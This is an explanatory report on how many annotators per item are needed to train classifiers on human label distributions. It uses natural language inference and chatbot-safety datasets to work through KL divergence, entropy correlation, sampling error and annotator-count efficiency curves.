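# How many annotators per item are needed to train a model on label distributions

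## What does it mean to train on a label distribution?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people have labelled, such as reviews labelled by sentiment or chatbot replies labelled by safety. Often several people, called annotators, label the same example, or item, and they don't all agree. The usual practice is to keep only the most common label. Training on a label distribution means keeping the share of annotators who chose each label and training the model to predict how a group of people would split across the labels. This takes more annotators per item than picking the most common label does, and because annotators cost money, it matters how many more are needed.

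When 100 annotators judge how two sentences relate, 62 might say that the second follows from the first, 25 that the first leaves the matter open, and 13 that the two contradict each other. Kohli (2026) gives this as a typical split in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. The hard label is "follows", so the training target is 100/0/0, the same as for an item that 99 annotators labeled "follows". The soft label is 62/25/13, which includes the votes of the 38 annotators outside the majority but does not record who they were.

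A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which measures how far those probabilities are from the target. Suppose the model already predicts 62/25/13, matching the soft label. Its loss against the hard label is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48, so training keeps pushing the probability of "follows" towards 100%. Its loss against the soft label is zero, so training leaves the prediction unchanged. A model trained only on hard labels therefore learns to make confident predictions on items that people are unsure about.

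### The two tasks

In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Taking the premise as true, the annotator decides whether the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The field's working definition of the task rests on what a person reading the premise would typically infer, not on strict logic; *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes it from earlier work. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the ChaosNLI dataset, in which 100 people labeled each pair. One premise describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that "the person is falling to safety". Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral, and it is hard to call either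 answer wrong.

The other task is judging whether a chatbot conversation is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. They asked a varied group of annotators whether the last reply was harmful, biased, misleading and so on, and the annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". In one conversation, reproduced in the benchmark *SimBench* (2025), the chatbot asks whether the person is going to be okay. The person says all is fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One annotator might find that reply considerate, while another might think it brushes off someone in trouble.

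### Is disagreement information or error?

In the older view, every item has one true label, and a vote can recover it when careless or confused annotators obscure it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) calls this the source-filter model. It is plainly right for some tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives the example of counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where there is one correct count and any other answer is a mistake. Error can also dominate in tasks that leave more room for interpretation. Uma and colleagues cite an analysis of a large corpus in which annotators marked what pronouns and other phrases refer to. Annotators disagreed on 64.3% of the items, and ambiguity accounted for only 12.6% of those cases.

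Natural language inference data also contains annotation mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a sentence explaining each label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. One premise said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators had chosen neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. On review, the last two rejected their own answers. Annotators rejected their own answers on 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%. Some may have been persuaded by the other annotators' explanations rather than discovering a mistake. Even so, some variation remained after the team removed every label that the annotators who chose it no longer defended, with the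 average number of different labels per item falling from 1.76 to 1.50.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the noise explanation more directly. They asked 50 people per sentence pair to rate the hypothesis on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around one right answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. They fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For about 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second group, and the extra groups generally carried over to the held-back ratings. People who cite the study as proof of pervasive disagreement tend to leave out that most pairs fit one answer. Showing annotators a whole paragraph of context increased the spread of their ratings, though Pavlick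 and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

Legitimate disagreement among annotators has several causes, which *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts into uncertain sentence meaning, guidelines that leave cases open, and annotator behaviour. Stricter guidelines can settle the open cases, but they can also make the labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so tightly that their annotators agreed very well. The resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a violent crime series, which made them useless as a record of what viewers think.

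For safety labels, the argument concerns values rather than ambiguity. Aroyo and colleagues expect people with different backgrounds to judge harm differently, and think a dataset should preserve this diversity. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go furthest, arguing that such variation deserves protection for its own sake, whether or not it improves a model. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compare chatbot answers, where over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. This is close to the reverse of the pronoun figures, which supports Kraus and Kroll's position that the meaning of disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. But in a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators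 and from pairs of annotators who regularly sided with or against each other, so a label distribution depends partly on who the annotators are as well as on the item.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. She also lists telling variation from error as an open problem. Adding annotators does not solve this problem for soft labels. A majority vote can outweigh scattered mistakes, but a soft label includes them. For example, if one answer in twenty is a misclick, 100 annotators will contribute about five misclicks to the distribution. Low agreement is not a reliable sign of error either, because it may reflect real variation. Nie and colleagues therefore screened their annotators on easy items with a near-unanimous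 answer, and Aroyo and colleagues removed people who rushed or who gave every conversation the same label.

Whether the variation that survives such screening helps a model depends on having enough good annotators, which most datasets lack. Uma and colleagues compared training methods across several language and image tasks. When a substantial dataset had many judgments per item from good annotators, training directly on soft labels beat training on a single expert-approved label, even when models were scored on agreement with that single label. On the other datasets, combining the two kinds of label generally did best by the same measure.

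### Why most datasets stop at three to five

Kohli puts the usual number of annotators at three to five per item, as do Aroyo and colleagues. The number is similar in evaluation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) surveyed experiments with human ratings at a leading language-processing conference and found that 57% collected three ratings per item.

Collecting only a few labels per item made sense when the goal was to find one right answer. Expert projects traditionally gathered two or three labels and then had someone settle the differences. When cheap online labour arrived, the question became how many amateurs could replace an expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had people rate the emotions in news headlines and found that the average of four non-experts matched a single expert. If four people can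 find the right answer, the money for a fifth label is better spent on another item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, trace to 2014 a recommendation to build training data from more items with only one label each.

Cost also limits how many labels each item gets. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for a batch of ten items, or about 5 cents per label. At that rate, five labels on each of 10,000 items cost $2,500, and 100 labels on each cost $50,000. But five labels may not be enough even to identify the majority label. For a picture caption about a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of the five original annotators accepted that she "is listening to music", but 93 of 100 new annotators chose neutral.

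### Measuring the match: KL divergence and entropy

To judge a model trained on soft labels one needs a standard, and the standard is the reference distribution: the shares among all the annotators available for an item. Write h for the reference distribution, p for the model's prediction and K for the number of possible labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(h ‖ p) = h₁ ln(h₁/p₁) + h₂ ln(h₂/p₂) + … + h_K ln(h_K/p_K)

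It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so lower is better. Suppose that a model predicts 85/10/5 for the opening item, where people split 62/25/13. The three terms are

0.62 × ln(0.62/0.85) = −0.196
0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.229
0.13 × ln(0.13/0.05) = 0.124

and they add up to about 0.16. A prediction of 98/1/1, the sort that hard labels encourage, scores 0.85. Nearly all of the penalty comes from giving too little probability to answers that people did choose, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. KL divergence is also the loss that Kohli uses to train on soft labels. With a hard label as the target it reduces to the ordinary loss for classifiers, so the two kinds of training differ in their targets and not in their mathematics.

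Entropy describes a single distribution and involves no comparison:

H(h) = −(h₁ log₂ h₁ + h₂ log₂ h₂ + … + h_K log₂ h_K)

Unanimity gives zero. An even three-way split gives log₂ 3, or 1.58, the most that three labels allow. The opening item comes to 1.31 and the 85/10/5 prediction to 0.75, so the model treats the item as much less contested than it is. (The formulas use different logarithms, following common usage. The base only changes the unit.)

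### Measuring the ranking: entropy correlation

Sometimes the exact shares matter less than knowing which items people disagree on. For example, a company might let a model handle the clear cases and send the contested ones to human reviewers. Entropy correlation measures how well a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement. It is the Pearson correlation r, across items, between the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of the model's prediction. Plank credits the measure to a 2020 paper by Uma and co-authors. A value of 1 means that the model's uncertainty rises linearly with human disagreement, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that the model tends to be more certain on items where people disagree more.

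Four invented items show how far the two measures can part. Each split gives the percentages for the three labels.

| Item | People | Entropy | Model A | Entropy | Model B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62/25/13 | 1.31 | 78/15/7 | 0.96 | 92/5/3 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 70/20/10 | 1.16 | 76/16/8 | 1.02 | 94/4/2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 80/15/5 | 0.88 | 74/17/9 | 1.07 | 96/3/1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 90/8/2 | 0.54 | 72/18/10 | 1.12 | 98/1/1 | 0.16 |
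| Average KL divergence | | | 0.05 | | 0.23 | |
| Entropy correlation | | | −0.98 | | 0.99 | |

Model A predicts almost the same moderate distribution for every item. It is never far off, so its KL divergence is low, but the small differences between its predictions are in the wrong direction. It ranks item 4 as the most contested, even though 90% of people agree on that item. Model B is far too confident on every item, so its KL divergence is high, but it ranks the four items correctly by how contested they are.

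Entropy correlation also misses some errors, because entropy depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which labels they belong to. The distributions 62/25/13 and 13/25/62 have the same entropy, so a model could swap the entailment and contradiction shares on every item and still get a perfect correlation.

### How to read an efficiency curve

An efficiency curve plots either measure against N, the number of annotators per item. Hiring new annotators for every value of N would be wasteful, so researchers sample from a dataset that already has many annotators per item. For N = 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, Kohli randomly draws N of each training item's 100 annotators, turns their answers into a soft label for that item, trains a model on these labels, and scores it on separate test items against the reference distribution. Because the choice of annotators and the training are both random,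 Kohli repeats the process with five draws for each of five training runs and averages the 25 scores at each N.

KL divergence and entropy correlation have different scales and point in opposite directions. To put them on one plot, Kohli converts each into a percentage of the improvement captured:

percentage captured at N = 100 × (score at N − hard-label score) / (full-pool score − hard-label score)

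If training on hard labels gives a KL divergence of 0.24, the full pool gives 0.14, and five annotators give 0.16, then five annotators achieve 80% of the possible reduction (0.08 of 0.10). If entropy correlation is 0.45 with hard labels, 0.65 with the full pool, and 0.55 with five annotators, then five annotators achieve 50% of the possible improvement on that metric.

On this scale, 0% is the score from training on hard labels. Each hard label is a majority vote rather than one annotator's answer, and a vote among 100 people takes as many answers as the soft label from the same 100. The top of the scale, 100%, is the score this model achieved with these items and everyone's answers, which in the example is a correlation of only 0.65. Because 90% of a large improvement and 90% of a negligible one appear at the same height on the plot, the raw scores should appear beside the curve.

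## How well do N annotators reveal the distribution of a single item?

The N people who label an item are a sample of everyone who could have labelled it, and another N people would have chosen each label in somewhat different proportions. This sampling error exists before any model is trained, and its size can be calculated with standard statistics.

We assume that each item has a true distribution h, the share each label would get if everyone in the relevant population labelled the item. The shares observed among N annotators are ĥ. The reference distribution is the ĥ of the whole annotator pool, so it can differ from h. That difference didn't matter for defining the metrics, but it does from here on. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explicitly makes the simplest assumption about annotators, that they draw their labels independently from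 the same distribution.

### The error in the observed shares

Take 62/25/13 as the true distribution of the opening item. The number of annotators who choose "follows" behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads 62% of the time. Its variance is N × 0.62 × 0.38, so the variance of the share is 0.62 × 0.38 / N. The observed shares are right on average, which means that this variance is the whole of the expected squared error. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) adds up the variances for all K labels:

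expected squared error = [h₁(1 − h₁) + … + h_K(1 − h_K)] / N = [1 − (h₁² + … + h_K²)] / N

The numerator, 0.536 for this item, is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give different labels. It is zero when everyone agrees and at most 0.667 with three possible labels, so the items people disagree on most are the hardest to measure.

The squared error is inversely proportional to N, so halving the error in percentage points takes four times as many annotators. The observed share for "follows" is typically off by 28 points with three annotators, 15 with ten and 5 with 100.

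### The same error in KL divergence

Let dᵢ be the error in the share of label i. When the errors are small,

KL(ĥ ‖ h) ≈ ½ (d₁²/h₁ + … + d_K²/h_K)

The average of dᵢ² is the variance hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/N. Dividing it by hᵢ leaves (1 − hᵢ)/N, and because the shares sum to one, adding up the K labels gives (K − 1)/N. So

expected KL(ĥ ‖ h) ≈ (K − 1)/(2N)

The shares cancel out of the formula, so the error measured this way depends on the number of labels and annotators, and hardly at all on how contested the item is. Labels that almost nobody would choose are an exception, because they add less error than the formula assigns them. The formula is an approximation for large N. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper limit of ln(1 + (K − 1)/N) for any N. Individual items vary widely around the average. In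 large samples with three labels, the standard deviation of the divergence is as large as its mean.

These results hold for KL(ĥ ‖ h), with the observed shares first. A label with no votes adds nothing to that divergence, because 0 × ln 0 counts as zero. The reverse divergence, KL(h ‖ ĥ), is infinite whenever a label that some people would choose gets no votes from the N annotators. That can happen at any N, so the average is always infinite. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small imaginary count to every label. The best version brings the average error for the least favourable h back to about (K − 1)/(2N), and adding one vote per label keeps it below (K − 1)/N. Kohli tries the same method on training labels and calls it Dirichlet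 smoothing.

Training on soft labels and scoring against the reference distribution both avoid the infinite case, because they put the observed shares first in the formula. But a zero in a training target still pushes the model's probability for that label towards zero, even if 13% of people would have chosen it.

### What 3, 10, 20 and 100 annotators would see

The formulas and an exact count of the possible samples give the following results for the 62/25/13 item, whose true entropy is 1.31 bits.

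| N | Expected squared error | KL by the formula | KL, exact average | 13% label gets no votes | All annotators agree | Average entropy of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.179 | 0.333 | 0.379 | 66% | 26% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 25% | 0.8% | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 6% | under 0.01% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | about one in a million | practically never | 1.30 |

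Three annotators usually include no one who would choose the item's least common label. About a quarter of the time, all three agree, so the item looks settled even though 38% of people would choose a label other than the most common one.

How often a unanimous vote hides disagreement depends on the mix of items in the dataset. Suppose half the items split 62/25/13 and the other half 98/1/1. Three annotators agree on 26% of the first kind and 94% of the second, so more than a fifth of the items that look unanimous are disputed ones. With ten annotators, that falls to about 1%. Three annotators also split two to one on 6% of the 98/1/1 items, which makes those items look more disputed than they are. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical model to the votes on natural language inference items rather than trust raw vote shares to show the uncertainty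 in the labels.

### Why small samples understate disagreement

The second problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the entropy of the shares is too low on average, even though the shares themselves are right on average. Three annotators can produce only three entropies: 0 if they agree, 0.92 if they split two to one, and 1.58 if each chooses a different label. The average over all possible samples is 0.76, while the true entropy is 1.31.

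The reason follows from the definition of KL divergence. Using natural logarithms throughout,

KL(ĥ ‖ h) = −H(ĥ) − (ĥ₁ ln h₁ + … + ĥ_K ln h_K)

Average both sides over all possible samples. Each ĥᵢ averages to hᵢ, so the part in brackets, with its minus sign, becomes the true entropy H(h), and

average KL(ĥ ‖ h) = H(h) − average H(ĥ)

KL divergence is never negative, so the average sample entropy can never exceed the true entropy. The shortfall exactly equals the KL error already calculated, which is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. At N = 3 the shortfall is 0.379 nats, or 0.55 bits, which is the difference between the true entropy of 1.31 bits and the average sample entropy of 0.76 bits.

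Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, reach the same result from the curved shape of the entropy function and trace it to a 1955 paper by Miller. The error can change conclusions. When they repeated a study of how the grammatical gender of nouns relates to the adjectives around them, a better estimator nearly halved the measured association. (Words have far more possible values than an item has labels, which makes the problem worse there.)

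The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2N) to every estimate. This corrects the average entropy but doesn't improve entropy correlation, because adding the same constant to every item doesn't change a correlation. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives a common variant that counts only the labels that received votes. This variant adds nothing to a unanimous sample, so a disputed item on which three annotators happened to agree still has an estimated entropy of zero.

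### Why noise lowers a correlation

Random scatter lowers entropy correlation more than the shortfall does. With three annotators, the sample entropy of the 62/25/13 item has a standard deviation of 0.50 bits. Some disputed items will look clear and vice versa, so even if a model predicted every true entropy exactly, its predictions would correlate imperfectly with the observed entropies.

Statisticians call this attenuation, and Spearman published the formula for it in 1904. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, restate it in terms of variances, which amounts to

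observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

where the reliability of a measurement is

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise)

Noise in the measured entropy of people's answers, x, lowers its correlation with the entropy of the model's prediction, y. The noise increases the spread of x, which is in the denominator of the correlation, but adds nothing to the covariance in the numerator because it is unrelated to y. The model's entropy needs no sampling, so y has a reliability of 1.

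Suppose that true entropies have a standard deviation of 0.4 bits across items, and that every item is as noisy as this one. With three annotators, the reliability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.39, and a perfect model would show a correlation of only 0.63. The correlation could reach about 0.9 with 20 annotators and about 0.98 with 100.

Labelling more items doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the lowered value more precise. The effect also occurs in practice. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers repeatedly drew small subsets of people's test data, and the correlations between tests tended to fall below their true values.

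Dividing the observed correlation by the square roots of the reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this estimate can be far off because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the noise is the same size whatever the true value. This isn't so for entropy, because a truly unanimous item has no sampling noise. The correction is therefore better for judging roughly how much noise weakens the correlation than for recovering the true value.

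### The reference distribution is also a sample

A pool of 100 annotators is large, but it is still a sample. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, are explicit that the ChaosNLI distributions they score against are not error-free pictures of a population. For KL divergence the consequence is simple. If a model predicts p for an item without having seen that item's votes, then on average

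KL(ĥ ‖ p) = KL(h ‖ p) + [H(h) − average H(ĥ)]

The bracketed term is again the entropy shortfall, so a noisy reference adds about (K − 1)/(2N) to every model's score, where N is now the number of annotators behind the reference. Even a perfect model would score about 0.01 with three labels and 100 annotators, and about 0.009 with two labels and 58 annotators, the smallest pool in Kohli's version of DICES.

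We can test this with one of Kohli's checks, which trained models on 80 of each item's annotators and scored them against the other 20. The formula predicts an added error of 0.05 for a reference of 20 people and 0.01 for one of 100, so scores should worsen by about 0.04. The soft-label model's KL divergence rose by 0.035, from 0.136 to 0.171. The best score for label smoothing, which softens every hard label by the same amount and needs no extra annotators, went from about 0.18 to 0.21. Both models got worse by nearly the predicted amount, and the gap between them hardly changed.

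Entropy correlation also fell, from 0.643 to 0.577 (10%) for soft labels and from 0.487 to 0.425 (13%) for hard labels. These drops are slightly larger than the roughly 8% in the illustration above. Here the noise multiplies the scores instead of adding to them.

Efficiency curves show the percentage of improvement captured, so a constant added to every KL score cancels out, as does a common factor multiplying every correlation. Noise in the reference should therefore distort the raw scores much more than the shape of the curve.

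To measure the limit directly, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from new annotators for 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The KL divergence between the old and new labels was 0.041 and 0.038 for the two sets of sentence pairs. Two independent samples of 100 should differ by about twice 0.01, or 0.02, so the measured values look too high. Rare labels are probably the reason, since a label that one group used once and the other never used can add a lot to the KL divergence. Results for the Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that stays finite when a label has no votes, support this explanation. Independent samples with three reasonably common labels should give an average distance of about 0.063, and the measured values were 0.061 and 0.070. For a third task with only two labels, the predicted distance is 0.040 and the measured distance was 0.042.

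Human samples also provide a benchmark for models, since no model can be expected to score perfectly. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and treated the resulting shares as the predictions of a classifier about as good as one could realistically hope for. Two such simulated classifiers had almost the same pattern of errors, while the errors of a conventionally trained model reached far higher. The comparison somewhat understates the human samples' errors, because their 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them.

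The same overlap affects any small sample drawn from a pool. Fifty annotators out of 100 make up half the pool, so their expected squared distance from the pool's shares is only about half of what the formula gives for independent draws. At N = 100 the distance is zero because the sample is the whole pool. The overlap doesn't reduce the distance from the true distribution, which is still 0.005 for 100 annotators.

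### When the draws are not independent

In practice, the same people label many items. Nie and colleagues employed 1,639 people for one set of sentence pairs and 1,744 for the other, with an average of about 92 labels per person. The formulas for a single item still hold if the N people who label it are a random selection from the population, because their answers are then independent draws from h, even if each person has strong labeling habits.

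The total number of different annotators matters as well as the number per item. Suppose half the people in a population are strict about what counts as entailment and half are lenient, and the same ten people label a whole dataset. There is about a one in six chance that seven or more of them are strict, which would skew the label shares toward strict judgments on every item. Even a thousand items would not average out this bias, and a model trained on them would learn it. With ten new people for each item, the imbalances between strict and lenient annotators would mostly cancel across the dataset.

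Scores can hide the problem when the same group labels both the training and the test items. The group's habits then affect both the model's predictions and the reference distribution, so the two agree better than the model would agree with the public. Saccenti and colleagues point out that errors shared by two variables can create correlation, whereas independent errors only reduce it.

Answers to a single item can also be correlated, for example when annotators see each other's answers, or when they all come from one narrow group but the labels are supposed to represent a wider public. Let ρ be the average correlation between two annotators' deviations from h. The expected squared error is then no longer proportional to 1/N but to

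1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ

Li and colleagues use this relation for panels of language models, and survey statisticians have long used it for people sampled in clusters. Even a small ρ matters when N is large. With ρ = 0.05, ten annotators are equivalent to about seven independent ones and 100 are equivalent to about 17. The equivalent number never exceeds 20, however many annotators are added.

The two separate groups of annotators in ChaosNLI differed by about as much as independent draws would, which suggests that the simple formulas are a fair approximation for annotators from this source. But both groups came from the same crowdsourcing site and passed the same screening, so comparing them would not reveal any bias they share. Adding more annotators from the same site would not remove that bias.

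## How does a model improve as annotators are added in natural language inference?

A model learns from thousands of items, so its predictions can be better than the few labels on any single item. If ten sentence pairs raise the same kind of doubt and each has three labels, the model can learn about that doubt from 30 labels. The sampling formulas don't cover this effect, so researchers have to train models on labels from different numbers of annotators and measure the results. Kohli (May 2026, revised October 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of distribution match and entropy correlation for natural language inference.

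### The sentence pairs in ChaosNLI

Kohli took all the labels from ChaosNLI. To build that dataset, Nie and colleagues started from the development sets of two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, which have about 10,000 sentence pairs each and five labels per pair. They kept only the pairs where the winning label had three of the five votes. This left 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, or roughly 15% of each set, and they collected 100 new labels for every one. (Another part of ChaosNLI covers a task with two possible labels.)

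ChaosNLI was built to study disagreement, so its pairs were chosen for low agreement and are much more contested than ordinary data. A pilot collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of those pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

A three-to-two split among five people is weak evidence of real disagreement, and some of the pairs turned out to be fairly clear. About a fifth of the 3,113 pairs have an entropy below 0.66 bits, equivalent to a split of about 87/10/3. Another fifth are above 1.21 bits. The 62/25/13 split that Kohli calls typical has an entropy of 1.31 bits, which puts it in the most contested fifth.

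Some of the recorded disagreement must also be error. Annotators had to answer five easy pairs correctly before they could start, and 40% failed. After that, about one in ten of the pairs they saw was a check with a near-unanimous answer. With practice, the annotators who stayed got about 92% of these checks right, which suggests that about eight of every 100 labels on a pair with one obvious answer are mistakes.

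### Training on 3 to 100 annotators

Kohli split the pairs into 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. The model, DeBERTa-v3-base, has 86 million parameters and takes both sentences as a single input. Kohli started from a copy already trained on the task with hard labels from three large datasets, so the experiment measures how well a classifier that can already do the task learns to predict disagreement. In each run, Kohli trained the model for five passes through the training pairs and kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation pairs.

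With five model seeds and five draws of annotators for each, the average scores were:

| N | KL divergence | Improvement captured | Entropy correlation | Improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
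| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Soft labels from three annotators beat hard labels from a vote of 100 on both measures, using 6,537 answers in total instead of 217,900. Kohli's hard labels are also better than the ones most projects have. The most common label among the original five votes differed from the most common among the 100 on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

With three annotators, the model has already achieved most of its total reduction in KL divergence but only half of its total gain in entropy correlation. The gap between these two shares narrows from 30 percentage points with three annotators to 17 with ten and 5 with 20. Kohli tested each gap across the five model seeds and found it statistically significant up to 20 annotators but not at 50. Label smoothing achieves part of the reduction in KL divergence without any extra annotators.

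Going from 10 annotators to 100 lowers KL divergence by 0.009 and raises entropy correlation by 0.044, for ten times the annotation cost. 100% is a modest standard, because even with everyone's answers the model has a KL divergence of 0.135 from the reference distributions, whereas two separate groups of 100 people differed by only about 0.04. The curve is nearly flat at 100 annotators, so closing that gap would probably take a better model or more items.

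The model also did better than its own training labels. Kohli found that the entropy of labels from three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 answers, while the model trained on such labels reached 0.569 on pairs it had never seen. Its earlier training explains much of this, since it scored 0.482 with hard labels alone. The rest probably comes from combining the answers to many similar pairs.

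### How firm are the thresholds?

Kohli reports that the model captures 90% of the improvement with about 10 annotators for KL divergence and 20 to 50 for entropy correlation, though these numbers vary with the model seed. KL divergence first passed 90% at 10 annotators for three of the five seeds and at 20 for the other two. Entropy correlation first passed it at 20 annotators for two seeds and at 50 for three. With 10 annotators, the model captured 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence and 65% to 80% of the improvement in entropy correlation. For some seeds, entropy correlation hardly changed between 5 and 10 annotators.

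The thresholds may be closer together than they look, because Kohli tested no values of N between 20 and 50. A seed that first passed 90% at N = 50 may have needed only 25 annotators. On the averaged curve, entropy correlation is at 89% with 20 annotators, and a straight line from there to the point at N = 50 crosses 90% at about 23.

The number of annotators needed also depends on the 90% threshold. Three annotators are enough to capture 80% of the improvement in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needs between 10 and 20. To capture 95%, both measures need between 20 and 50. The choice of measure therefore matters less to the budget of a project that wants 95% of the improvement than to one that would accept 80%.

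All five model seeds used the same 467 test pairs, so the differences between seeds don't show how much the results depend on the choice of pairs. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.65 measured on 467 items has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparisons between different values of N are more reliable because they share the same pairs. Kohli also divided the data in two other ways, but in those divisions trained only on hard labels and on the full 100 annotators. The improvement in entropy correlation was 0.106 in one division and 0.196 in the other, compared with 0.156 in the main one. Since the total improvement varies this much, the number of annotators needed to reach 90% of it could vary too.

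### A second model

Kohli repeated the curve with RoBERTa-large, an older and larger model with 355 million parameters, using one model seed and five draws of annotators.

| N | KL divergence | Improvement captured | Entropy correlation | Improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.366 | 0% | 0.356 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.174 | 86% | 0.500 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.161 | 92% | 0.526 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.158 | 93% | 0.520 | 61% |
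| 20 | 0.152 | 96% | 0.566 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.147 | 98% | 0.620 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.143 | 100% | 0.625 | 100% |

KL divergence again reaches a larger share of its improvement than entropy correlation at small N, with a lead of 32 percentage points at three annotators. It passes 90% at N = 5, while entropy correlation does not do so until N = 50, a wider gap than before. With 20 annotators, entropy correlation has reached only 78% of its improvement, compared with 89% for DeBERTa.

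KL divergence improves faster partly because it starts from a worse score. With ten annotators, RoBERTa's KL divergence is 0.015 above its final value, and DeBERTa's is 0.009 above. Yet RoBERTa has achieved a larger share of its total improvement, 93% against 91%, because its score with hard labels was so poor. A percentage threshold from one model is therefore a poor guide to how close another will be to its best score.

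### Scoring against held-out answers

When Kohli tested against 20 held-out answers per pair, soft labels still did better than hard labels. This supports the claim that soft labels help, but it doesn't test the thresholds, because Kohli always trained on the other 80 answers.

Kohli's experiment also doesn't show how well the model would predict the answers of new annotators. ChaosNLI gives the number of votes for each label without identifying who cast them, so Kohli could hold out some of the answers but couldn't hold out everything a particular annotator had answered.

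The missing annotator identities limit the main curve in the same way. Drawing N answers separately for each pair simulates a project that spreads its work over many annotators, so the curve may be too optimistic for a project in which the same ten people label every pair.

### Earlier curves for accuracy

*Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (Kadasi and Singh, 2023) used ChaosNLI to measure how accuracy changes as the number of labels per item, N, goes from 1 to 100. Accuracy here is how often the model's top label matches the most common human label. Kadasi and Singh trained five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on the large SNLI and MNLI training sets, then on N labels for each ChaosNLI pair. For each N, they averaged the results from ten random draws.

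Kadasi and Singh concluded that adding annotators does not always produce a better model. When RoBERTa was trained on label distributions for the SNLI pairs, its accuracy peaked at 74.1% with 20 annotators per pair and stayed roughly level up to 80.

Their curves rose overall. For models trained on label distributions, the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy averaged 11 percentage points on the SNLI pairs and 18 on the MNLI pairs. (These averages follow from their results table. Their text gives the same figures with the datasets swapped.) But in this experiment the test labels also came from only N annotators. With N = 1, the "correct" answer to a test pair is one person's opinion. If annotators split 62/25/13 on a pair, a model that picks the most popular label will agree with that person only 62% of the time. As N grows, the most common test label becomes more stable, and accuracy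 rises even if the model has learned nothing new.

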